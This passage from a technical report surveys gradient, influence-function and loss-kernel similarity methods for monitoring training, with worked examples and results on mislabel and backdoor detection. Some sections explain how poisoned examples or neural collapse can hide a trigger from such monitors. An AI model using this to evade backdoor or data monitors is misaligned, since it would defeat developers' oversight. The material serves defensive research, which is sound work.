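Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, wanted a measure of similarity that did not require choosing a layer. They showed that in a fully connected network the tangent kernel can be written as

K(x, x′) = Σᵢ λᵢ(x, x′) hᵢ(x) hᵢ(x′)

where hᵢ is an activation, the sum covers every layer, and λᵢ measures how strongly the output depends, on both examples, on the neurons that use hᵢ. The activation tables of the previous section give every neuron in one layer the same weight. In the three-weight network, the inputs have weight a² and the hidden value w·x has weight 1. If a were 0, the similarity of the inputs wouldn't count at all, because no change to w could affect the output.

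With this weighting, the kernel can predict how training on one example will affect the model's output on another, rather than only describe how the model currently relates them. Two prompts can have similar activations at some layer while the model's answers depend on different neurons in later layers, in which case training on one prompt may have little effect on the answer to the other. The prediction is only accurate for small steps from the current checkpoint, because the kernel itself changes during training.

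Charpiat and colleagues proved that if the cosine between two gradients is exactly 1 in an ordinary single-output network, the two outputs are equal. In practice, they rarely saw negative cosines.

They used the measure to explain how a network had learned to align satellite photographs with maps of buildings, even though the maps in its training data were badly misplaced. Three rounds of training and realigning the data had reduced the median error from 18 pixels to 3.5. They argued that errors in the labels average out over examples that the network treats as similar, and they estimated from the kernel that this averaging reduced the noise to about a fiftieth.

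In one of the three rounds, the sampled image patches all looked more similar to everything else than in the other rounds, which a monitor could have mistaken for an alarming change. Charpiat and colleagues suspect that training had stopped before the average gradient reached 0, which would add a common component to every example's gradient. Centring the gradients should remove most of this effect.

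### Influence functions

The tangent kernel describes one training step. Influence functions, which come from robust statistics, estimate the effect of retraining a model to completion on slightly different data. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to modern machine learning.

Suppose the weights minimise the average training loss, so that its gradient is 0. Now give training example z a little extra weight ε. This adds ε∇L(z) to the gradient, and the weights have to move until the total is 0 again. How far they move depends on the Hessian H, the table of second derivatives of the average loss, which gives how fast the gradient changes as the weights do:

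Δweights ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z)

The loss on another example z′ then changes by ε times the influence:

I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Removing z from a training set of n examples corresponds to ε = −1/n.

Apart from its sign, influence has the same form as the tangent kernel, with a matrix between two gradients. In the tangent kernel, that matrix is the identity. Influence also uses gradients of the loss instead of the output, so it needs labels and is small when the model already fits either example well.

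The inverse Hessian can change which training examples look important. Suppose a model has two weights and H is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so the loss is 100 times as curved along the first weight as along the second. Let the gradient of z′ be (1, 1), and let training examples A and B have gradients (5, 0) and (0, 1). Plain inner products with the gradient of z′ give 5 for A and 1 for B. Including the inverse Hessian changes the magnitudes to 0.05 and 1. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as measuring the resistance of the other training examples. A's gradient is large, but it lies in a direction where moving the weights would raise the loss on much of the data.

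### Why the Hessian is a problem

For a model with p weights, the Hessian has p² entries, and Koh and Liang estimated that forming and inverting it exactly takes about np² + p³ operations for n training examples. With a billion weights, p³ is 10²⁷. They avoided building the matrix by using products of the Hessian with single vectors, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. Many studies of language models use K-FAC, which approximates the Hessian using small factors for each layer.

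A more basic difficulty is that the inverse may not exist. As *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains, a network with more weights than it needs usually has many equally good solutions. The loss is flat along the directions between them, so computing the inverse would mean dividing by a curvature of 0. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so some curvatures can still be negative.

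The usual fix is to replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a related matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and add a constant λ to its diagonal. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that the result is always invertible and tends to work well. But if λ is very large, the Gauss–Newton part has little effect and the score becomes a rescaled inner product of gradients.

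*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the mismatch to researchers checking the estimates against networks retrained from scratch. With λ added, the formula instead approximates the effect of removing an example while keeping the weights and predictions close to their current values. In most of the networks they tested, the error in estimating that effect was at most a tenth of the mismatch with retraining.

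Monitoring concerns the checkpoint that exists, so the effect of a local change to it matters more than what a different run might have produced. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) takes another approach, avoiding the inverse Hessian by sampling weights near the checkpoint.

### Does the matrix help in practice?

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence methods on small language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every sentence they could find that contained a grammatical construction, and retrained the model to confirm that it had learned the construction from those sentences. Then they checked whether influence scores computed on the original model ranked the same sentences highly. Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest of three methods. K-FAC was the best on all four constructions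 and close to the best on facts.

Even the better methods' results varied by grammatical construction. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the same construction. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%, while a keyword search scored 100%. Many of the highly ranked sentences without a reflexive were still relevant in some way, such as "the boy hurt his knee".

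For facts, the best score was 35%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects (Paris without France, for instance), and 19% mentioned both. Sentence fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." were another problem. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to dividing by the length of the gradient, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses this division, though, to stop sentences with large gradients from dominating. A developer who uses these scores to find the source of a bad behaviour should therefore read the top examples before removing any.

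### Grouping digits without labels

In *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, He and Su (2019) tested whether the effect of one example on another reveals unlabelled groups of examples. They call a network locally elastic if a training step on one input changes its predictions on similar inputs much more than on dissimilar ones. In their experiments, networks with nonlinear layers were locally elastic, but purely linear ones were not.

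In one experiment, researchers gave the same label to 1,000 handwritten digits of two kinds, such as 5s and 9s. They then trained a network to tell these digits from a second set of 4s and 8s. After each training step on one of the first 1,000 digits, they recorded how much the predictions on the others had changed. Dividing these changes by the learning rate and the slope of the loss approximates the tangent kernel. They used the resulting matrix to split the 1,000 digits into two clusters.

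The table gives the percentage of digits that ended up in the right cluster, where 50% is chance. It compares the method on a small convolutional network with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and with K-means on the activations of ResNet-152, a large network trained on other images:

| Digits | K-means | Gradient similarity | ResNet-152 activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 9 | 56.3 | 97.6 | 82.0 |
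| 7 and 9 | 55.5 | 91.3 | 93.1 |
| 3 and 8 | 76.5 | 87.4 | 96.0 |
| 3 and 5 | 69.0 | 75.3 | 65.8 |
| 4 and 9 | 54.5 | 69.5 | 94.2 |
| 5 and 8 | 50.4 | 64.1 | 85.2 |

The result for 5s and 9s is impressive because the training labels didn't distinguish them. Monitoring involves a similar task when a few examples within one class share a trigger or a misleading background. But activations from the larger network did better on four of the six pairs, and the method barely worked on harder images. On six pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the best of its four versions scored between 53.5% and 63.0%.

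He and Su also got better clusters when they started from trained weights than from random ones. This is further evidence that the useful information in the kernel comes from training.

### Finding wrong labels

The most developed practical use of gradient similarity is finding mislabelled training examples. A wrong label usually conflicts with the labels of similar examples, so the model has to make a special adjustment to fit it. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) recommends ranking examples by self-influence, which is an example's influence on its own loss and tends to be large when the label is wrong.

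Influence methods work well for finding mislabelled examples among simple images. *f-INE* (2025) mislabelled 20% of the handwritten digits in MNIST and compared several methods of finding them. Its own method and TracIn, which adds up the inner products of gradients over saved checkpoints, performed almost equally well, and classical influence functions scored a few points lower. Medical images were harder in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026). For a misclassified digit, all ten of the most harmful training images had wrong labels, but for a misclassified chest X-ray only three of the ten did.

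Self-influence can miss wrong labels late in training. For standard classifiers, the gradient of the loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the label. Once the model has memorised a wrong label, p is close to 1 and the gradient almost disappears, just as it does for a correct label. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) cancels this factor by dividing each gradient by its total size. The method then takes the absolute value of every entry, which shows how the gradient is spread across the network, and compares the result with the average for each class. It flags an example if the example fits better when relabelled as the closest other class.

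This is a relational signal, because the inner product with a class average is the average of the inner products with the members of that class. Li and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 images with labels from human annotators, about 40% of which were wrong in the noisiest set. After the models had memorised at least 99% of the wrong labels, the method separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96. The loss, gradient size and self-influence reached only 0.73 to 0.76. On clean training sets, the method flagged at most 1.0% of examples.

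How gradients compared with activations depended heavily on how long the model had trained. After two passes through the data, the same test on last-layer activations worked slightly better than the gradient version. After forty passes, one of the models had memorised the errors so thoroughly that the activation test flagged at most 5.9% of the training set, even when 58% of the labels were wrong. A developer who keeps early checkpoints may therefore not need gradients to find wrong labels. TracIn, which uses saved checkpoints, did about as well as Li and colleagues' method, with an average AUROC of 0.935 against 0.949.

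Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025), in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, detected label errors more reliably with activations than with gradient inner products, gradient cosines, TracIn or influence functions. They trained BERT on web-search snippets and film reviews with some labels changed, then checked whether each example's label matched those of its nearest neighbours in last-layer activations. Removing the most suspicious fifth of the snippets and retraining raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.4% with activation cosines, but lowered it to 73.8% with gradient cosines. The two studies may not conflict, because Dang and colleagues used the checkpoint that did best on validation data, which may have memorised fewer errors, and they didn't test Li and colleagues' way of rescaling gradients.

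Both methods depend on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones among similar examples. If every medical answer in a fine-tuning set is harmful, none of them contradicts the others, so a method that detects exceptions will flag few of them.

### What it costs

Computing the gradients for n examples takes n backward passes, about as much work as training on them once. If the model has p weights, storing the gradients takes np numbers, and comparing every pair takes about n²p multiplications. With 1,000 examples and a billion weights, each checkpoint requires a trillion stored numbers (2 terabytes at two bytes each) and 10¹⁵ multiplications. Storing the activations of a 4,096-neuron layer for the same examples takes only 4.1 million numbers.

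| Version | Numbers stored | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradients | 1 trillion | Nothing |
| Average similarity only | 1 billion | Which examples pair up |
| Random projection to 4,096 numbers | 4.1 million | Weak similarities |
| Last layer of 4,096 neurons | 4.1 million | Changes in earlier layers |

The average version is a shortcut from Charpiat and colleagues, who add up all the normalised gradients and take the inner product of each one with the total. This takes time proportional to np instead of n²p, and the result shows how many near neighbours each example has. The average would have missed the change from animals to backgrounds in the cow and camel tables, because every row kept the same average.

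A random projection multiplies each gradient by a fixed random matrix, which shortens it to k numbers and roughly preserves inner products. The typical error in a cosine is about 1/√k, or 0.016 for k = 4,096, and halving that error takes four times as many numbers. At k = 4,096, a cluster of examples with cosines of 0.3 would still be obvious, but a single cosine of 0.01 would be indistinguishable from error. The monitor still has to compute each full gradient before shortening it.

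Computing gradients for only the last layer avoids most of the backward pass. If that layer is linear, the gradient of an output with respect to its weights is the layer's input activations, so the tangent kernel is a table of activation similarities between examples. Dang and colleagues show that with gradients of the loss, each entry is the activation similarity multiplied by the inner product of the two examples' prediction errors.

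In the three-weight network with a = 1 and w = (1, 0), the last-layer kernel of x′ = (0, 1) with itself is (w·x′)² = 0, which would mean that training on x′ can't change the network's output on x′. The full kernel is 1, because it also accounts for changes to w. As a compromise between the two, Li and colleagues used one set of weights from each of the last four blocks of their network. Checking 5,000 images took 14 to 27 seconds on one GPU, about a hundredth of the model's training time.

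## Similarity from losses that vary together

A gradient gives the slope of the loss at one setting of the weights. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) instead measures how the loss on each example changes under small movements of the weights. If the same movements raise the loss on two examples, the model probably relies on the same weights for both.

One reason not to rely on a single setting of the weights is that many settings can produce the same function. In the three-weight network of the previous section, f(x) = a(w·x), doubling a and halving w leaves every output unchanged. But starting from a = 1 and w = (1, 1), this change lowers the tangent kernel between (1, 0) and (0, 1) from 1 to 0.25. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models with this kind of redundancy, therefore studies the whole region of weights with low loss.

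### From random weights to a matrix

Let w* be the trained weights, L(w) the average training loss and n the number of training examples. Adam and colleagues draw random weights from the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L(w)) × exp(−(γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The first factor makes weights with a high loss unlikely, and the second keeps the draws near the trained model. Researchers tune nβ as a single number. The other setting, γ, is the localisation strength. A weight with no effect on the loss would vary around its trained value with a standard deviation of 1/√γ, which is 0.1 for γ = 100 and 0.016 for γ = 4,000.

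It isn't feasible to draw from this distribution directly when a model has millions of weights. Adam and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts at w* and repeats the update

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (ε/2)[nβ ∇L_B(wₜ) + γ(wₜ − w*)] + √ε ξₜ

where L_B is the average loss on a random batch, ε is the step size, and ξₜ is a fresh list of random numbers from the standard normal distribution, one per weight. The first term in the brackets is an ordinary training step and the second pulls the weights back towards w*. They run several of these chains, discard the early steps, and compute the loss on every probe example at each remaining step.

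The loss kernel is the covariance of these losses:

K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)]

Here are invented losses for three examples at four draws of the weights:

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Example B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Example C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A and B rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.027. The covariance of A and C is 0, because C's loss is as likely to be high when A's is low as when A's is high. B's loss moves twice as far as A's, and large movements like this can dominate the matrix, so Adam and colleagues usually work with the correlation:

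R(z, z′) = K(z, z′) / √(K(z, z) K(z′, z′))

For A and B, R is 1. The matrix K has no negative eigenvalues, as a kernel requires, because any weighted sum of the losses has a variance of at least 0. Computing K, like computing influence, requires a correct answer for each example, which for a language model is the next token of the text.

### The link to gradients

When the weights move only a little, the loss on an example changes by about g · (w − w*), where g is its gradient. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* uses this to approximate the covariance, treating the sampling distribution as a normal distribution. With H as the Hessian of the average loss, the result is

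K(z, z′) ≈ gᵀ(nβH + γI)⁻¹g′

This is the influence formula from the previous section, up to sign and scale, with γ in place of λ. When γ is very large, the formula again reduces to a rescaled inner product of gradients.

The choice of γ can therefore change which examples look related. In the earlier example, the Hessian had entries 100 and 1, the gradient of z′ was (1, 1), and training examples A and B had gradients (5, 0) and (0, 1). With nβ = 1 and γ = 1, the formula gives 0.05 for A and 0.5 for B. A scores higher than B when γ is above 23.75, and at γ = 1,000 A's score is more than four times B's.

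The covariance also includes effects that the gradient doesn't capture. With squared error, an example that the model fits exactly has a loss gradient of 0, but its loss still rises when the weights move enough to change its output. If u and v are the changes in two such outputs, and they are jointly normal with mean 0, the covariance of the losses ½u² and ½v² is ½Cov(u, v)². This is positive whether the outputs tend to move in the same direction or in opposite directions, so the loss kernel can detect that two well-fitted examples are linked, but not the direction of the link.

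These formulas are only a rough guide because the normal approximation assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction from a single minimum. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* notes that this is false for neural networks.

### Separate weights give zero covariance

Suppose a network handles task A using only the weights w_A and task B using only the weights w_B. The training loss is then a sum of two parts, one depending on w_A and the other on w_B. The squared distance from the trained weights splits in the same way. Since the exponential of a sum is a product,

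p(w) = p_A(w_A) × p_B(w_B)

This means w_A and w_B vary independently. The loss on an example from task A depends only on w_A, and the loss on one from task B depends only on w_B, so the covariance of the two losses is 0.

Adam and colleagues doubt that real networks divide so cleanly into separate mechanisms. They point to polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated things, and suggest that separate mechanisms might appear only after a change of coordinates. The converse of the result is false. If two weights u and v vary independently by the same amount, losses that change by u + v and u − v have a covariance of 0, even though both losses depend on both weights.

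They tested the prediction on a two-layer transformer trained to add and divide modulo 97, where only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts (so 90 + 10 = 3). The network reached 100% accuracy on its training set. They then computed the loss kernel for 10,000 problems, half of each type. Covariances between an addition and a division were close to 0, while those between two problems of the same type were much larger. A map based on the correlations showed one cluster for each operation and a small third one for divisions of 0, where the answer is always 0.

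This was an easy test because the two operations used different tokens for the same numbers, so the network had separate input weights for each task before it learned anything. Adam and colleagues also say they do not understand the network's internal workings well enough to tell whether it meets the conditions of the proof. They report an AUROC of 0.931 for telling the tasks apart, but this comes from how much each example's loss rose on average when the weights moved, so it does not measure how well the covariances would have separated the tasks.

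### A map of ImageNet

For a more realistic test, Adam and colleagues used Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They computed the loss kernel for 10,000 images that the model had not trained on. An image's closest neighbours often shared its texture, shape, colour or layout. One group showed people playing sports, for instance, and another showed electronics on a white background.

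They mapped the images with UMAP, an algorithm that keeps near neighbours close together, using 1 − R as the distance. Animals and objects formed the two main regions, with fruit and vegetables in between. Within the animal region, dogs, primates, birds and insects each had their own area.

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, where a fox terrier is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal. To compare the kernel with this hierarchy, Adam and colleagues took each image's 30 closest neighbours, leaving out images of the same class. They counted how often a neighbour shared a WordNet category with the image and divided this by the rate for random pairs. The ratio was above 1, and it was highest for categories of intermediate breadth. This is good evidence that the kernel contains more information than the training labels, which don't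 indicate that a terrier and a poodle are both dogs.

The loss kernel's grouping of dogs is weaker evidence for choosing it over a similarity matrix that takes less compute, because activations from an image classifier may well group dogs together too. Adam and colleagues describe the relationship between the loss kernel and activation similarity as an open question.

### A thousand wrong labels

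In the experiment closest to monitoring, Adam and colleagues gave 1,000 random training images the wrong label and trained Inception-v1 until it converged. They expected memorising these images to require very precise weights, so that a small change to them would raise the loss sharply.

The mislabelled images formed a distinct cluster on the map, a result that depends on how images relate to one another. However, the AUROC of 95.8% that Adam and colleagues report for detecting them comes from the variance of each image's own loss. These variances are the diagonal of the matrix, K(z, z), and involve no comparison between images. They averaged 2.138 for mislabelled images and 1.112 for the others.

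In this report's terms, the score is for a loss-based signal, because a developer could get it from the same sampling run without computing any covariances between images. Adam and colleagues give no score for a detector that uses only the off-diagonal entries, so it's unclear whether using the cluster would have exposed any wrong labels that the variances missed. The same fragility might even explain part of the clustering, if any movement that disturbs memorised answers tends to raise the loss on all of them at once.

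The theory gives some support for using the diagonal. The sum of the variances over the training set estimates the singular fluctuation, which determines how much worse a Bayesian model does on new data than on its training data. Adam and colleagues present this as intuition for why memorised examples should stand out, but say that the kinds of generalisation involved are not immediately related to the memorisation they tested.

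### Two ways to misread the matrix

Adam and colleagues found that they could recover every image's label by running SGLD for ten steps on an untrained network. The last layer has a separate set of weights for each class. Random noise that raises the score for "goldfish" across many images therefore lowers the loss on all the images labelled goldfish, whatever they show. At some settings, this effect dominates the correlations in trained networks too. When drawing their maps, the researchers prevented the algorithm from treating two images with the same label as neighbours.

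Neat blocks of examples with the same label are therefore not evidence of learning. Poisoned examples that all have the attacker's chosen label would correlate with one another even if the model had not learned the trigger. A monitor should compare them with clean examples that have the same label, or keep the last layer fixed during sampling.

The localisation strength, γ, also causes problems because it changes which images are neighbours. At γ = 100, an image's neighbours tended to share its colour, and blue images had especially low correlations with orange ones. At γ = 1,300, colour had much less influence, and neighbours were more likely to belong to nearby WordNet categories. The kernel stabilised between γ = 900 and γ = 1,500, meaning that kernels computed with different high values of γ had a CKA close to 1.

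The model may well use both colour and object type, so neither result is wrong. But two checkpoints are comparable only if the monitor uses the same settings for both, and even that may not be enough. If the weights grow during training, the same γ allows smaller movements relative to the weights' size, which could change the matrix without any change in what the model has learned.

*Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) offers a comparison from physics, using a simulated grid of tiny magnets that tend to align with their neighbours. A wall with one small gap divides the grid down the middle. At moderate temperatures, a magnet in the left half covaried more than 25 times as strongly with the left half as with the right. At high temperatures both covariances were small, and near the temperature at which the whole grid aligns, the ratio fell towards 1. The covariances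 therefore revealed the wall over only part of the temperature range, even though it was present throughout.

### What sampling costs

The ImageNet kernel took three hours on four A100 GPUs, or 12 GPU-hours. Following 100 checkpoints in the same way would take 1,200.

Most of the computation goes into measuring the losses. Adam and colleagues kept 500 draws from each of 15 chains and evaluated all 10,000 images at every draw, for a total of 75 million forward passes. Moving the weights required only about 2.3 million forward and backward passes. A probe set of 200 images would reduce the 75 million to 1.5 million, so a monitor could require much less computation than the map. It would still take far longer than recording one set of activations per checkpoint, which needs only 200 forward passes.

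Memory is less of a problem than it is for gradients. The monitor stores one loss per example per draw, which comes to 75 million numbers for the ImageNet run, regardless of the model's size.

### Bayesian influence functions

The loss kernel is a symmetric version of the Bayesian influence function, which measures how extra weight on one training example would change the expected loss on another example. To see why this is a covariance, give training example i a weight sᵢ in the sampling distribution, so that the first factor becomes exp(−Σ sᵢℓᵢ(w)). Differentiating the expected loss on z gives

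dE[ℓ(z)]/dsᵢ = −(E[ℓ(z)ℓᵢ] − E[ℓ(z)]E[ℓᵢ]) = −Cov[ℓ(z), ℓᵢ]

A positive covariance therefore predicts that more emphasis on example i would lower the loss on z. Computing it doesn't require changing the data or retraining the model. The prediction is exact for weights drawn at random from the sampling distribution, but an approximation for a network trained in the usual way.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* tested the approximation by retraining. In each run, the researchers trained 100 small image networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and checked how well each subset's summed influence scores predicted the resulting losses. The Bayesian method did about as well as EK-FAC, a refinement of the K-FAC approximation, and consistently better than inner products of gradients. EK-FAC was about five times faster on these networks, which had 2 million weights.

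The results for language models were worse. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, on Wikipedia articles and repeated the test. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and actual losses:

| Method | Correlation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Inner product of gradients | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Bayesian influence | 0.110 | 0.112 |

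The Bayesian method came last even though its score was the best from a wide search over settings. The researchers attribute this to the sampling and expect better methods to do as well as the others. Until then, a developer fine-tuning a language model has little reason to prefer the covariance to the simpler gradient score for predicting how a training example will affect the model.

On the largest models tested, with up to 2.8 billion weights, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC for a small number of queries. It also gives a score for every pair of tokens. In Pythia-2.8B, the highest correlations were between words and their translations ("She" and "elle") and between numbers and their spellings ("3" and "three").

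The two methods sometimes disagree about the direction of an effect. For a photograph of a lemon, the Bayesian scores implied that training on oranges would help, while EK-FAC implied that it would hurt. The researchers suggest that both may be right, because oranges could help a model recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell a lemon from an orange. On this view, the sampling settings determine how fine a distinction the covariance reflects.

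### Susceptibilities and 510 clusters

Susceptibilities use the same sampling but measure how examples relate to parts of the model. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, define the susceptibility of a component C, such as one attention head, to a token y that follows a text x as

χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w)]

where φ_C is the rise in the average loss when only the weights of C move, and ℓ_xy is the loss on that token. Each token gets one number per component, and the full list describes which parts of the model its prediction depends on. The numbers themselves are not similarities between examples, but the distances between two tokens' lists are, so clusters based on those distances are a relational signal.

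Gordon and colleagues computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, using 32 components. They linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours and searched for groups with many links inside and few to the outside, which gave 510 clusters. Some uses of the same symbol fell into different clusters, such as asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for formatting, or opening and closing quotation marks. Other clusters contained different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject.

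Sparse autoencoders provided a separate check on the clusters. These networks are trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and the features often correspond to recognisable concepts. A cluster counted as a match if some feature was unusually active on at least 80% of a sample of its tokens. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. Almost all the matching features were active on fewer than 5% of tokens from other clusters.

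The match rate is difficult to interpret. The features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, because none were available for Pythia-14M. Some clusters may also be easy to match, because there were about 98,000 features across three layers and many clusters contain only one token in one kind of context, such as the exponent 2. A cluster without a match could still be real, because the clustering puts each token in only one group, while several features can be active on a token at once. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate.

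As a control, they repeated the analysis with nβ = 0, which removes the loss from the sampling distribution and leaves plain random noise around the trained weights. The number of clusters fell to 288, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer separated. Favouring low-loss weights therefore seems to add useful information.

The method has not yet become more informative as models get larger. It found between 241 and 358 clusters in models with 31 million to 1.4 billion weights, although larger models presumably learn more patterns. Gordon and colleagues mention harder sampling and noisier distances as possible reasons. For the largest models, the method took up to five days on 40 H200 GPUs, or 4,800 GPU-hours, per checkpoint.

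Later work uses susceptibilities to change models as well as to study them. *Patterning* (2026) reverses the calculation, starting from a desired change in the model's internal structure and working out which changes to the training data should produce it. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies this to reward models, which score answers when other models are trained and can learn to favour long answers. It uses susceptibilities to diagnose this bias, then reweights the training pairs and retrains the reward model. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) extends the approach beyond language.

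### How far the weights move

All these methods assume that the sampler stays close enough to the trained model to describe it. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that this assumption can fail. In Pythia-1B, SGLD with the usual localisation moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When they made the localisation strong enough to preserve the predictions, the loss had almost no effect on the draws, which were little more than random noise around the trained weights.

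Ji and colleagues studied the local learning coefficient, which measures how many directions in weight space the data constrain. The loss kernel relies on the same sampler, so both problems could affect it too. If the draws change the predictions, the covariances partly describe models other than the one being studied. If the draws are only noise and the movements are small, the formula above reduces to the inner product of the gradients, which a developer can compute without sampling.

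Tests on simpler networks are more encouraging. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared samplers on deep linear networks, whose local learning coefficient is known exactly. The samplers recovered meaningful information about the region around the trained weights, although no theory guarantees this. The best was a version of SGLD that adjusts the step size for each weight, the kind Gordon and colleagues also used.

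Ji and colleagues' solution is to move one component at a time and reject any draw outside a region where the predictions stay the same. They also compute the result expected from the curvature of the loss alone for the same draws, to see what the sampling adds. A developer could check the loss kernel similarly by recording how much the predictions on the probe set change during sampling and comparing the covariances with those given by the gradient formula.

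## Ordinary change during training and when to raise an alarm

A similarity matrix computed at every checkpoint will change during every run, even when nothing goes wrong. A network starts with random weights and has to learn which examples belong together, so much of the change is learning. A developer needs to know what healthy change looks like before setting an alarm.

### Fast at first

In 2020, Stanislav Fort and colleagues measured how quickly the tangent kernel changes while image networks train. It changed rapidly during the first few passes through the data and much more slowly after that. An alarm with a threshold suited to late training would therefore go off constantly at the start.

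Guo and colleagues later studied what the kernel becomes. They trained a network to separate points on a circle from points inside it, then found the 100 training points whose gradients were most similar to that of a chosen point. As training went on, more of these neighbours came from the chosen point's own class, although its nearest neighbours by ordinary distance came from both classes. In image networks, the similarity between different classes fell to nearly 0.

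This sorting didn't extend to unfamiliar examples. After the network was trained on the digits 0 to 4, its gradients formed a clear cluster for each of those digits but not for 5 to 9. A probe set about subjects missing from the training data may therefore show little structure, however long training lasts.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, describes the size of the kernel between pairs of handwritten digits as relatively stable during training. But size doesn't include the sign, so the direction of an effect could still reverse.

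### Animals before dogs

The loss kernel also develops in a regular order. Adam and colleagues computed it at several checkpoints of Inception-v1 as the model learned ImageNet, and mapped the images with the same settings each time:

| Training step | What the map showed |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost no structure, apart from a few outliers |
| 710 | A gradual separation of animals from objects |
| 1,388 | The first clear clusters, including dogs |
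| 3,290 | Many separate subgroups |
| 5,298 | Stable groups that resemble the WordNet hierarchy |

A backdoor monitor would check for tight new clusters, but the one at step 1,388 was an ordinary group of dogs. Adam and colleagues show this development in a series of maps but don't measure how far the kernel moved between checkpoints, so their results don't give developers a normal range for that movement.

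### Late training can erase differences

In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described what happens when a classifier keeps training after it already gets every training example right. In the last hidden layer, the activations for each class shrink towards a single point, and the points for different classes end up equally far apart. They called this neural collapse. With C classes of equal size, the cosine similarities after centring approach

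1 for two examples of the same class, and −1/(C − 1) for two examples of different classes

With ten classes, the second number is −0.11. At that stage the matrix contains only the training labels.

Suppose an attacker puts a sticker on some pictures of cows and labels them camels. After a complete collapse, the stickered cows would have a similarity of 1 with every camel in the training set, so searching the camels for an odd subgroup would find nothing. With only two classes, their similarity to ordinary cows would be −1, so comparing cows with and without stickers would still reveal the backdoor.

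Collapse can hide shortcuts. If the activations of Sagawa and colleagues' waterbird network had collapsed, those for training pictures of waterbirds on land would coincide with those for waterbirds on water, even though the network often failed on new pictures of waterbirds on land. Collapse may also explain why Li and colleagues' activation test missed most wrong labels after forty passes through the data. A monitor can reduce the problem by using probes that are not in the training set, measuring earlier layers and keeping earlier checkpoints.

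### Why influence can peak and change sign

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, predicted how the covariance of two losses should behave when a network moves from one way of solving a task to another. Suppose that the sampled weights fall into two regions, or phases, called U and V. In U the network can only tell animals from plants, for example, while in V it can also tell mammals from birds. The law of total covariance splits the covariance into two parts:

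Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = average covariance within a phase + covariance of the phase averages

Let π be the probability of U, and let Δᵢ be the average loss on example i in U minus its average in V. The average loss in U is then (1 − π)Δᵢ above the overall mean, and the average in V is πΔᵢ below it. The second part of the covariance is therefore

π(1 − π)²ΔᵢΔⱼ + (1 − π)π²ΔᵢΔⱼ = π(1 − π)ΔᵢΔⱼ

This is largest when the two phases are equally likely. If the losses on both examples fall from 2 to 1 between U and V, it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.25 at an even split and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 at 95 to 5. If one loss rises from 1 to 2 instead, the signs are reversed. The totals below assume an average covariance within each phase of 0.1:

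| Split between phases | Extra, both losses fall | Total | Extra, one loss rises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| 95 to 5 | 0.0475 | 0.1475 | −0.0475 | 0.0525 |

In the last column, the two examples go from helping each other to interfering with each other, and will return to helping each other once the transition is over. The extra term grows with Δᵢ and Δⱼ, so the peaks are largest for the examples on which the two phases disagree most. A monitor could use the largest peaks to identify what a transition changes.

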